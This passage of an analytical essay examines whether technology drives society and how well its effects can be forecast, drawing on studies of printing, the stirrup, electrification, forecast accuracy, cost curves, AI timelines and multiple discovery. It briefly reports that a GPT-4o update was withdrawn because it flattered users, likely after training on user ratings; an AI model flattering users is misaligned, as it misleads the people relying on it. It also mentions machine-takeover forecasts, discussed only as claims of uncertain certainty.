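If the result is right, it is strong evidence that technology's influence extends far, because a farming tool affected opinions about women centuries later, among people who have never farmed. The blog essay *Water Above the Ocean*, by a self-described "technodeterminist", uses the result to argue that this influence is also strong enough for one to predict much of a society's character from how it produces things. The evidence for that is weaker, since the plough and the other five factors in the historical data together explain about 14 per cent of the variation in who did the farm work, although the records are rough, which lowers that figure.

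The claim that technology shapes every part of life is also supposed to cover change, but ancestral plough use cannot explain recent change. Europeans and Americans mostly descend from plough users, and their views about women's work changed greatly in the later twentieth century while their ancestry stayed the same. Newer technologies may have contributed. Alesina and colleagues list technological change and medical improvements among the likely causes, along with economic development and the mix of industries.

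### Presses and ports

Johannes Gutenberg set up his printing press in Mainz around 1450. By 1500, at least 205 European cities had a press, and the price of books had fallen by about two-thirds. Yet economists studying whole countries had found no sign that printing raised productivity or income, so Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, studied cities instead. City populations are known for centuries in which nobody recorded incomes, and people tended to move to places that were doing well.

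Printers might simply have picked promising cities, so Dittmar checked for this in two ways. First, he found that in the century before most presses arrived, the cities that later got them had not clearly grown faster than others. Second, he used distance from Mainz. The recipe for casting metal type was a trade secret, and the early printers were mostly Germans who had learned it from Gutenberg's circle, so cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Distance from Mainz predicted growth in a way that distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg did not.

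The table gives his main results, converted into how much larger a city with an early press would have become than a city that started at the same size without one.

| Comparison | Period | Approximate lead |
|---|---|---|
| Simple averages | 1500–1600 | 20% |
| Simple averages | 1500–1800 | 7% |
| Adjusted for size, location and institutions | 1400–1500 | 7%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Adjusted for the same things | 1500–1600 | 20% |
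| Adjusted for the same things | 1500–1800 | 35% |
| Using distance from Mainz | 1500–1600 | 78% |
| Ports only | 1500–1600 | 300% |
| Cities that were not ports | 1500–1600 | 10%, not distinguishable from zero |

The 78 per cent estimate has such a wide margin of error that the true lead could be almost nothing or more than 200 per cent. The smaller estimate is more precise but depends on the adjustments covering everything that mattered. Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for between 18 and 68 per cent of all European city growth in the sixteenth century. Even 18 per cent would be a lot for one invention, but the calculation assumes that cities with presses did not grow at the expense of cities without them.

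The last two rows matter most for judging how much printing contributed. Nearly the whole benefit went to ports, although the sample contains only 16 ports with an early press and 29 without. Dittmar attributes this to the hundreds of handbooks on arithmetic, bookkeeping and exchange rates that presses produced, which were most useful to merchants who traded over long distances. If so, a press and a harbour each added more to growth when a city had both, and there is no general answer to how much of the growth was due to printing. Asking which contributed more is like asking whether the length or the width of a field contributes more to its area. Many arguments about whether technology is the "main" cause of something have the same problem.

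Printing could also undo its own benefits. In Germany and the Netherlands, cities with early presses grew more slowly than others between 1500 and 1800. Religious wars caused much of this slower growth, and the same presses printed the pamphlets that fed those wars. A press's effect on a city also depended partly on how many rivals it had. In *New media, competition and growth*, Dittmar studied the early deaths of printers who ran their own firms and found that, after a death, new printers entered the market and the city had lasting competition.

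### The stirrup and feudalism

*Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), by the historian Lynn White, is the best-known attempt to trace a whole social order to a single device. White argued that the stirrup reached the Franks in the early eighth century. Stirrups let a rider hold a lance under his arm and strike with the weight of the horse rather than just the strength of his arm. On White's account, the Frankish ruler Charles Martel saw this advantage, but warhorses and armour were very expensive, so he seized church land and gave it to followers who promised to fight on horseback. This exchange of land for mounted service became the core of feudalism.

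Other historians soon attacked the argument, including Peter Sawyer in a 1963 review written with Rodney Hilton. In 1970 Bernard Bachrach examined the evidence on Martel's campaigns and found that the Frankish armies relied heavily on infantry and sieges, and that few horsemen's graves from the period contain stirrups. Charging with the lance under the arm became common only around the end of the eleventh century, more than three hundred years after Martel. Byzantine, Chinese and Avar horsemen also had stirrups, but their societies did not develop feudalism like the Franks'.

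White was a more careful determinist than his critics sometimes allowed. He knew that the Anglo-Saxons had stirrups but kept fighting on foot, and he wrote that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter." But if half a dozen peoples had the stirrup and only one developed feudalism, then feudalism has to be explained largely by what was different about that people rather than by the stirrup.

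### Who decided what a bicycle was?

Evidence that technology's influence on society is not one-way has to show society changing technology. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker gave the standard example in their 1984 essay *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*. The fashionable bicycle of the 1870s had a huge front wheel, and the rider sat on top of it. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and a little dangerous. Many women and older men feared it would throw them on their heads, and long skirts made it nearly impossible to ride. Pinch and Bijker said it was in effect two machines, a "macho" one to the first group and an "unsafe" one to the second.

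Manufacturers responded to both groups, and for some years they tried many designs. John Boyd Dunlop introduced the air-filled tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists, who were not bothered by vibration, laughed at it until riders using it began to win races. They then saw it as a way to go faster. Both groups could now want the same bicycle, and by the late 1890s the low model with two equal wheels had replaced the other designs.

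Users could not have just any design they wanted, however. On a bicycle without gears, a bigger wheel takes the rider further with each turn of the pedals, which is why makers built it so big. Once engineers had a reliable chain and sprockets, a small wheel could go just as fast, and the high wheel lost its main advantage. Physics limited which designs could work well, and within those limits makers decided when to build them, and for whom, based on what riders wanted.

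Movable type shows society's influence on a larger scale, because China's centuries-old writing system determined which printing technology was worth using there. Chinese printers had movable type by around the year 1000, more than four centuries before Gutenberg, according to the lecture slides *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024), but it did not displace carved wooden blocks in China until the nineteenth century. A European printer could set any page with several dozen different letters and signs, whereas a Chinese printer needed thousands of characters. Carving a page was also cheap, and a publisher could keep the blocks and print more copies as buyers appeared. Woodblock printing supported a flourishing book trade in China.

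Costs depend on social facts such as scripts and wages, so a determinist who attributes the outcome to cost has not given a purely technical explanation. Heilbroner gives the example of interchangeable parts, which manufacturers introduced in France and then in England without lasting success. The method became established in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guilds. The blog post *Technological inevitability* (2008) adds the water-mill, which the ancient world had but never fully developed. The general claim that influence runs only from technology to society is therefore false. It is harder to say whether society can change what gets invented, as well as when and how people use it, because separate societies have often invented the same things.

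### From electric motors to AI

Electricity reached factories long before it helped them much. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove American factory machinery. The economist Paul David studied the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. The first owners to electrify often just replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

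The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter, single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But these changes required new factories, and owners didn't want to scrap old ones that still made money. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new ones. Electric motors did not supply half of factory power until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David attributed about half of the speed-up to the spread of electric motors.

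For roughly forty years, then, electricity had growing reach but little weight in manufacturing. AI may be at a similar stage, as its reach is already wide. OpenAI said in February 2026 that more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week. That is about one person in nine, though it includes anyone who asked a single question. In the US Census Bureau's survey, 22 per cent of firms were using AI in the summer of 2026, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed that August. The survey counts a hairdresser and a bank as one firm each, so these percentages don't measure the share of the economy that uses AI.

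Wide use of a technology doesn't necessarily mean it has a large effect. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in August 2026 that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings was flat at 37 per cent.

This resembles David's factories, but it could have other explanations. The question about earnings is yes or no, so the effect could have doubled at every company that already had one without changing the figure. Competition may also have forced companies to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices, in which case AI could matter a great deal to the economy while barely affecting profits. The comparison with electricity is also a little too reassuring, because we already know that electricity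 eventually paid off, and a technology that never did would also have flat earnings in its early years. The survey does show that the spread of AI agents is not a reliable measure of their effects.

Public discussion of AI often skips these distinctions. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) argues that nearly every influential American who speaks about AI describes it as a force acting on society from outside, while scholars have long described technology as something that society shapes. Its main example is a lecture by Senator Bernie Sanders, who warned in October 2025 that AI could destroy almost 100 million American jobs in ten years. This criticism is only partly fair to Sanders. He does talk as if the technology were arriving by itself, but he also proposes a 32-hour week without loss of pay and higher taxes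 on the rich, which only make sense if law can change what AI does to people.

Users also influence AI. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because users complained that it flattered them. The company later said that one likely cause was its new use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, so users had probably helped to cause the behavior that their complaints reversed.

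Of the three readings, reach holds for technology in general, and AI is gaining it quickly. Weight holds in some places, such as the organization of factory work, but has to be shown case by case, and one-way influence fails. These findings are enough to support the more modest versions of the accelerationist claim that technology is pervasive. They don't support the weak-control claim, because how widely a technology spreads is separate from how well people can direct it. Electricity reaches almost every room in a rich country, but governments there regulate its voltage, its wiring and often its price. The Morris worm, a self-copying program that a student released in 1988, reached only a few thousand computers, but he could not stop it.

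## Can people foresee what a technology will do?

Robert Morris, the student who wrote and released the worm, did not foresee what it would do. He had programmed it to install itself one time in seven even on computers that reported already having a copy, and the extra copies slowed thousands of machines until nobody could use them.

Effects are one of four things that people try to forecast about a technology:

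- *Cost and performance*: how cheap or how good an existing technology will become.
- *Arrival*: when a technology that does not exist yet will first work.
- *Uses*: what people will do with it. In 1878 Thomas Edison listed ten uses for his phonograph, with dictation first and music fourth.
- *Effects*: what those uses will do to jobs, families, wars and everything else.

People have predicted the costs of many technologies well, but their predictions of when technologies will arrive have a mixed record. Hardly anyone has systematically checked predictions of how technologies will be used and what effects they will have, though the famous cases suggest that people are worse at these. So the claim that people barely control technology, to the extent that it rests on their lack of foresight, is truer of effects than of costs.

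### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that foresight about history must fail, whatever the record of individual forecasts. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked "historicism", his word for theories that claim to predict the course of history from its laws, rhythms or trends. His main target was Marxism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, works from Popper's own summary, which has five steps:

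1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there cannot be a theory of history that predicts events as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism, which looks for such a theory, is a mistake.

Popper's first premise, that knowledge shapes history, is close to the pervasiveness claim. New knowledge reaches most people through technology, so anyone who thinks technology shapes every domain of life has nearly accepted the premise. Unlike Land, Popper thus gives accelerationists an argument that leads from their first claim to part of their second. The more technology matters, the more one unexpected invention can upset a forecast. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not know what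 later generations would learn about growing food.

Popper defended the second premise by saying that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". For example, a chemist who could state next year's discovery in full would already have made it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he also argued that no society can predict its own future knowledge, because no scientific predictor can predict its own future results.

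Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this makes the premise true by definition. Defining "future knowledge" as things nobody knows yet doesn't show that there are many such things or that they will matter. People can also predict a discovery without being able to make it. Early in the twentieth century, some people expected television without knowing how to build a set.

The objection succeeds against Popper's claim to have a logical proof. But the essay also grants that past generations failed to anticipate an enormous amount of knowledge, and its author thinks more surprises are likely. Popper still has a useful generalization from experience. Its strength depends on how often inventions have surprised people, which researchers can at least try to count.

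Popper accepted conditional social predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow", such as an economist's forecast of what a tax cut will do under stated conditions. He rejected unconditional prophecy about whole epochs. He argued that astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated and keeps repeating the same motions, which is not true of human society.

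He also accused historicists of confusing laws with trends. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, so even a long-running one can end. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives the example of the American historian Henry Adams, who started from the rate at which coal output doubled and derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology and then for thought itself. In 1909, Adams predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

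The inventor Ray Kurzweil has a more careful version, the "Law of Accelerating Returns". He accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but expects a faster-improving one to replace it each time, until human and machine intelligence merge in the 2040s. Popper would have called this a trend too, because it depends on a suitable successor appearing each time.

Forecasting is also difficult because people read forecasts and react to them. McDonough points out that Marx's account of how capitalism would collapse gave capitalists a handbook for preventing it. It is unfair to count a warning as an error if it didn't come true because people acted on it, but excusing every failed warning this way would make warnings impossible to test.

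### Collingridge's dilemma

A technology's effects remain hard to foresee even after it has been invented. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it does harm, or will, and be able to change it. Early on they can change it easily, but they know too little about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

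Collingridge illustrated the early stage with the motor car. A British royal commission in the 1900s thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Few people owned cars then, so the commissioners could easily have changed a great deal, but they had no way to foresee a world with a billion cars.

By the time people worried about smog and traffic deaths, families had bought houses that they could reach only by car, and shops had moved to the edge of town. At this later stage, people know about the harms but still struggle to control the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that people and institutions adjust their behavior to a technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it form around it.

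The Collingridge dilemma seems distinct from the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a blog post on technology policy, disagrees and calls the dilemma in a sense a restatement of the pacing problem. But cars took decades to spread, so legislatures had plenty of time, and the dilemma arose anyway. Even a parliament that could pass a law in an afternoon would lack the information to write a good one early on. Collingridge's argument therefore does not depend on Land's claim that acceleration leaves less and less time to decide.

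Leaded petrol is an exception to this dilemma. In 1925, two years after it went on sale in the United States, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that it would poison people so gradually that nobody would notice in time. By then, he said, nearly everyone would be using it and many cars would run on nothing else. Scientists at the time disagreed about the danger, but Henderson had foreseen both the harm and the difficulty of reversing it. The United States did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

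Genus and Stirling stress that Collingridge proposed several ways to control technology with little foresight. Planners could keep more than one technical option open, prefer many small units to a few enormous ones, and choose designs that tolerate mistakes. For example, an electricity company that builds ten small power stations instead of a single giant one can change the design after the second. These methods don't require planners to know which mistakes they will make, and experience with similar decisions can be enough to avoid the big ones.

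### How often forecasts come true

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) measured how often technology forecasts fail, which neither man did. For *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, they collected about 300 old forecasts and checked whether and when each predicted event had happened. They counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30 per cent of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted date. An event predicted in 1990 for 2000 therefore had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

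By this rule, 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of those looking further ahead. Forecasters expected events too early about as often as too late. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more encouraging result. The two US Army researchers took 81 forecasts about ground warfare technology in 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), and the average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

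Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from their scoring rules. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if a tested system existed anywhere in the world by 2020, however long it had existed. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, found a 1964 prediction that the military would be using a light personal rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. That prediction counts as fully correct under a rule that requires only that a thing exist by a certain date.

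Kott and Perconti also acknowledge that they did not count the technologies that arrived without anyone in their sample predicting them. This is the most important gap for the weak-control claim. A general who in 1995 correctly predicted ten weapons but missed the one that decided the next war would score 100 per cent.

Mullins, who had worked on the study with Fye, checked 435 forecasts of ten years or more, including forecasts of population, energy and the economy. Success rates were 34 per cent at ten years, 33 per cent at eleven to twenty and 36 per cent beyond that. The rates barely differed, but longer forecasts were allowed more error. A ten-year forecast had to be right to within three years, and a thirty-year forecast to within nine. Economic forecasts did worst, with 17 successes in 91, which is discouraging because many effects of technology are economic. However, more than half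 of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which did poorly in general.

Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) covers 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called "very likely" in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, even though these were the ones Kahn and Wiener were most confident about.

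| Study | Forecasts | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, on technology | Right date, give or take 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, on several subjects | Same | 33–36%; technology alone 37% |
| *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* | 100, on technology | Panel judged them good and timely | Under 50%; computers and communication about 80% |
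| Kott and Perconti | 81, on military technology | Working system exists by 2020 | Average score 0.76 |

The first two rows show how much success rates can vary between studies. Long-range technology forecasts succeeded 14 per cent of the time in one study and 37 per cent in the other, although the same firm checked both sets by the same rule. The difference may be entirely because the forecasts came from different documents.

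Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the second study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, was disappointed by it. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) he argues that past exercises teach little, because forecasters hardly ever stated probabilities. A forecaster who is right half the time has judged his certainty well if he said he was 50 per cent sure, but was overconfident if he said 90 per cent. The exercises also seldom have a baseline for how hard the questions were, and a forecaster can get a perfect score on easy ones, such as whether the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years.

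The hit rates therefore don't measure skill, but they show that a published date for a new technology probably isn't close to correct.

### Costs that follow a curve

Computers were the exception in the 1967 forecasts, and Albright suggested that steady trends in their cost and capability were already visible by then. Many other products have shown such trends. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. The general form of his finding is now called Wright's law:

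cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Here *a* is the cost of the first unit, cumulative output is the number of units made so far, and *b* sets how quickly the cost falls. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and *b* is about 0.32. A product whose first unit costs £100 then follows this path:

| Units made so far | Doublings | Cost of the latest unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | £100 |
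| 2 | 1 | £80 |
| 4 | 2 | £64 |
| 8 | 3 | £51 |
| 1,024 | 10 | £11 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | £1.15 |

The formula contains no dates, so forecasting the price in 2035 also requires forecasting how many units people will buy by then. If cumulative output doubles every two years, the cost falls by nearly 11 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent if it doubles every ten years. A government can therefore make a product cheap sooner by subsidizing early sales, provided that making more units causes the cost to fall. The causation also runs the other way, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

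Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer, Quan Bui and Jessika Trancik tested Wright's law in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). Using cost and production records for 62 technologies, they fitted six formulas to the data available at various past dates and compared the predictions with later costs. Wright's law predicted costs most accurately, closely followed by a generalized form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. The two performed similarly because production had usually grown by a fairly steady percentage each year, which makes both formulas give the same curve.

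Farmer and François Lafond then worked out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), they treated the logarithm of cost as a steady downward drift with a random jolt each year. In the simplest version of their model, a forecast *h* years ahead, based on *m* years of data, has an error with variance

K² × (h + h²/m)

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly jolt. The first term comes from the jolts that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from having estimated the drift itself from limited data, and it grows faster, because a small mistake about the yearly rate compounds.

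Suppose a technology has become 10 per cent cheaper every year for twenty years, with random variation of about 10 per cent a year around that trend. The best guess for its cost in five years is 59 per cent of today's, with roughly two chances in three that it will be between 46 and 76 per cent. In twenty years, the best guess is 12 per cent, with the same odds that it will be between 6 and 23 per cent. The exact price is uncertain, but we can have high confidence that the product will be much cheaper. Farmer and Lafond tested a refined version of this method on past data for 53 technologies and found that the spread of the actual errors was about what the method predicted.

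Simple formulas can also predict better than experts. In 2021 Jing Meng and three colleagues compared experts' predictions of energy technology costs with those from Wright's and Moore's laws. Both mostly underestimated how far costs would fall by 2019, but the formulas came closer.

These successes involve technologies with long production records, and such records over-represent products that did well enough for someone to keep making them. The method also has to take each technology's rate from its own history, since the price of coal has no long-run downward trend and nuclear power has not become cheaper as solar panels have. It therefore cannot be applied to a machine that nobody has built.

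A cost forecast sometimes leads to a good forecast of uses. When Gordon Moore published his first projection for microchips in 1965, he said they would lead to home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable personal communications equipment. He was right about all three. But his predictions would not have helped a reader foresee what phones would do to newspapers, courtship or the attention of schoolchildren.

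### Forecasts about AI

Many AI forecasts come with dates and probabilities, which makes them easier to score than most forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. Some questions asked how well AI would do on standard tests by 2025. The institute scored the answers in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The table shows the probability each group had given to the results that AI systems achieved.

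| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, and the people with the best general forecasting records did worse than the experts. The four mistakes are not independent, though, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get all four questions wrong. The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. They overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would become and how many machines would be removing carbon dioxide from the air.

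*AI 2027* went wrong in the opposite direction. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published this scenario in April 2025. In it, a company has an AI system better than the best human programmers by March 2027, and AI far beyond human ability follows within the year. In February 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and judged that the measurable ones were coming true at about 65 per cent of the forecast speed, while most of the others were on schedule. At that speed, the superhuman programmer would arrive in early 2028, about 35 months after publication instead of 23.

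They assessed their own predictions, which calls for some caution, but they did not rate themselves highly. Their scenario was also not meant as a median forecast, and its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2028 when it came out. He had also once underestimated the pace of progress. In a 2021 essay, he expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, in 2025, but Meta announced a system that played at about that level in November 2022.

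Forecasts of when general-purpose AI will arrive have changed a lot within a few years. In 2020, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, expected the first general AI system in about fifty years, according to the careers organization 80,000 Hours. By December 2024 the median forecast was 2031. A Metaculus question list from July 2026 gives October 2032, so the predicted date was still a little over six years away, as it had been in late 2024.

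Sensible forecasters change their forecasts when new evidence comes in. But a shift of about forty years means that people who trusted the 2020 date were badly misled, unless the newer dates are wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel gives much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median forecast for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100. Part of the gap comes from the definition, which requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

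To show that a technology won't arrive, a forecaster must show that every possible version will fail, including versions nobody has thought of. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) explains this difficulty well, although its title is itself a confident negative forecast. The difficulty doesn't make arrival likely, because there are unforeseen obstacles as well as unforeseen paths.

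All these forecasts concern what AI can do, and its effects have proved harder to predict. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Software did become good at finding some diseases in scans, but in 2025 American training programmes offered a record number of places in radiology. Demand for radiologists depended on more than how well software could read scans. Reading scans is only part of the job, hospitals and insurers were slow to rely on software, and faster reading may have encouraged doctors to order more scans.

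### What weak foresight costs accelerationists

People's poor foresight about technology weakens accelerationists' predictions as well as their opponents'. If nobody can foresee what advanced AI will do to society, nobody can promise that it will end poverty or free people from work. Andreessen makes such promises in his manifesto. He could reply that technology has made people richer for two centuries, which is true and is some evidence. But that trend depends on certain conditions, and machines that do people's thinking for them might change those conditions enough to end it.

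Land has a similar problem. His forecast that the circuit of commerce and industry will outgrow its human hosts is an unconditional prophecy about a whole era, much like those Popper attacked in Marx. Land could answer that he predicts only the direction, not the details. Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who popularized the idea of a technological singularity, took this position in 1983, when he claimed to be surer of the outcome than of the process leading to it.

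People can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. A weak chess player can be sure of losing to a champion even if he can't say which moves will beat him. He can be sure because he knows the rules, knows that the champion is trying to win, and has thousands of earlier games as evidence. Forecasts of a machine takeover have no such record. The nearest thing to one is the long acceleration of population and output, which stopped in the twentieth century.

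The same standard applies to forecasts of disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book about superhuman AI *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is conditional, as Popper would have wanted, but the track record of forecasts about technology's effects does not support that much certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares also use the chess comparison, and they need to support it just as Land does.

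Warning that AI could cause a catastrophe takes much less foresight than predicting that it will bring abundance. The warning requires only a plausible way for the catastrophe to happen and some reason not to dismiss it, but anyone making the prediction has to rule out every serious way in which AI might not bring abundance. The difference lies in the strength of the claim, so saying that AI could end poverty also takes far less foresight than saying that it will kill everyone. Ignorance does not make all the outcomes equally likely, and what people should do about a danger of unknown size is a separate question.

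Among accelerationist views, Williams and Srnicek's fits the evidence best, because they ask only for likely ranges and corrections along the way. Farmer and Lafond's method gives such ranges for the cost of solar panels. Nobody has yet produced equally well-tested ranges for a new technology's effects on society, so left accelerationists would have to make most of their corrections after those effects appear, when Collingridge expected correction to be expensive.

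## Would the same technologies be invented whatever people chose?

An invention may be inevitable even if nobody foresees it. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) extend this idea to technology as a whole. They expect people to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way" whatever anyone chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but can't stop from reaching the bottom. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job there. Their interest in the conclusion is a reason to look closely at how they chose their examples, though it doesn't make them wrong.

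Barnett and colleagues picture technology as a tree in which each invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. They say people discover this tree rather than forge it, because nobody designed what depends on what. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that people will invent everything they could. A builder has to put up the walls before the roof, but he may never build the house. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, gives the example of computer security, where nothing requires tools for attack to come before tools for defence. (He also has a commercial interest, as co-founder of a company that builds AI to help individuals compete with automation.) Barnett and colleagues therefore need evidence that people make nearly every invention soon after it becomes possible. They cite cases where different inventors came up with the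 same thing independently, and similarities between civilizations.

### Inventors who arrived together

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found the same way to make aluminium cheaply. Both dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passed an electric current through it. Neither knew of the other's work. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937.

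The telephone is a less certain case. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for very similar devices on 14 February 1876, but a patent examiner later swore that he had shown Gray's document to Bell. He had earlier sworn that he had not, and historians still disagree about what happened.

When two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention, sociologists call it a multiple discovery, or a "multiple". "Are Inventions Inevitable?", a 1922 paper by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists about 150 of them, including calculus and natural selection. In 1961, the American sociologist Robert Merton went further and hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those with only one known discoverer (quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, a discovery usually looks unique because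 others stop looking once they hear of it.

That also makes the hypothesis hard to test, since news of a discovery nearly always spreads. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English physicist and chemist, is a rare exception. He left many of his results unpublished, and other people later made the same discoveries independently. This is better evidence than a race to the patent office, because it shows what happened when a discovery went unpublished.

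In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Knowledge and tools may accumulate without a plan, but governments, foundations and universities can direct investigators' attention. Barnett and colleagues quote Merton, but write as if invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are there. They could answer that profit will attract investigators, as it did for aluminium, but it does so less reliably for a vaccine whose users are too poor to pay for it.

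### What chance would produce

Multiples would also be common if inventors worked blindly. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined a tree with a thousand apples and a thousand blindfolded men, each of whom grabs one apple at random. Some apples get several hands and others get none. If μ is the average number of hands per apple, the share of apples with *k* hands is

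μᵏ × e^(−μ) / k!

With as many men as apples, μ is 1. Price set the result beside Merton's collection of roughly 260 multiples.

| Hands on the apple, or discoverers | Expected by chance, out of 1,000 | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | unknown |
| One | 368 | not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |

Merton's counts are close to what chance predicts, except that he found more cases with five or more discoverers. In Price's orchard, two or more people reach for 42 per cent of the apples that get picked, yet 37 per cent of all the apples are left untouched. A long list of multiples could therefore exist even if people missed more than a third of what they could have found.

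The lists are also biased, because Ogburn and Thomas recorded only successes that more than one person had. They could not list the ideas that nobody had, and did not try to count the ideas that only one person had. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that such lists show that multiples are possible, but not how common they are. He collects studies that tried to count them properly. He estimates from a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists that a researcher had about a 2.5 per cent chance of losing any given project to a rival. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in one database, 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Disputes at the American patent office suggest a far lower rate for inventions, about 0.02 per cent.

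Clancy then asks what would happen if a scientist dropped an idea. If somebody else has a 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody publishes it for twenty years is 0.97²⁰, or 54 per cent. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, that falls to 12 per cent. He thinks a 10 per cent chance is plausible for important work, because many people pursue ideas that are clearly valuable. For example, proteins that several people discovered independently led to papers with 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for other proteins.

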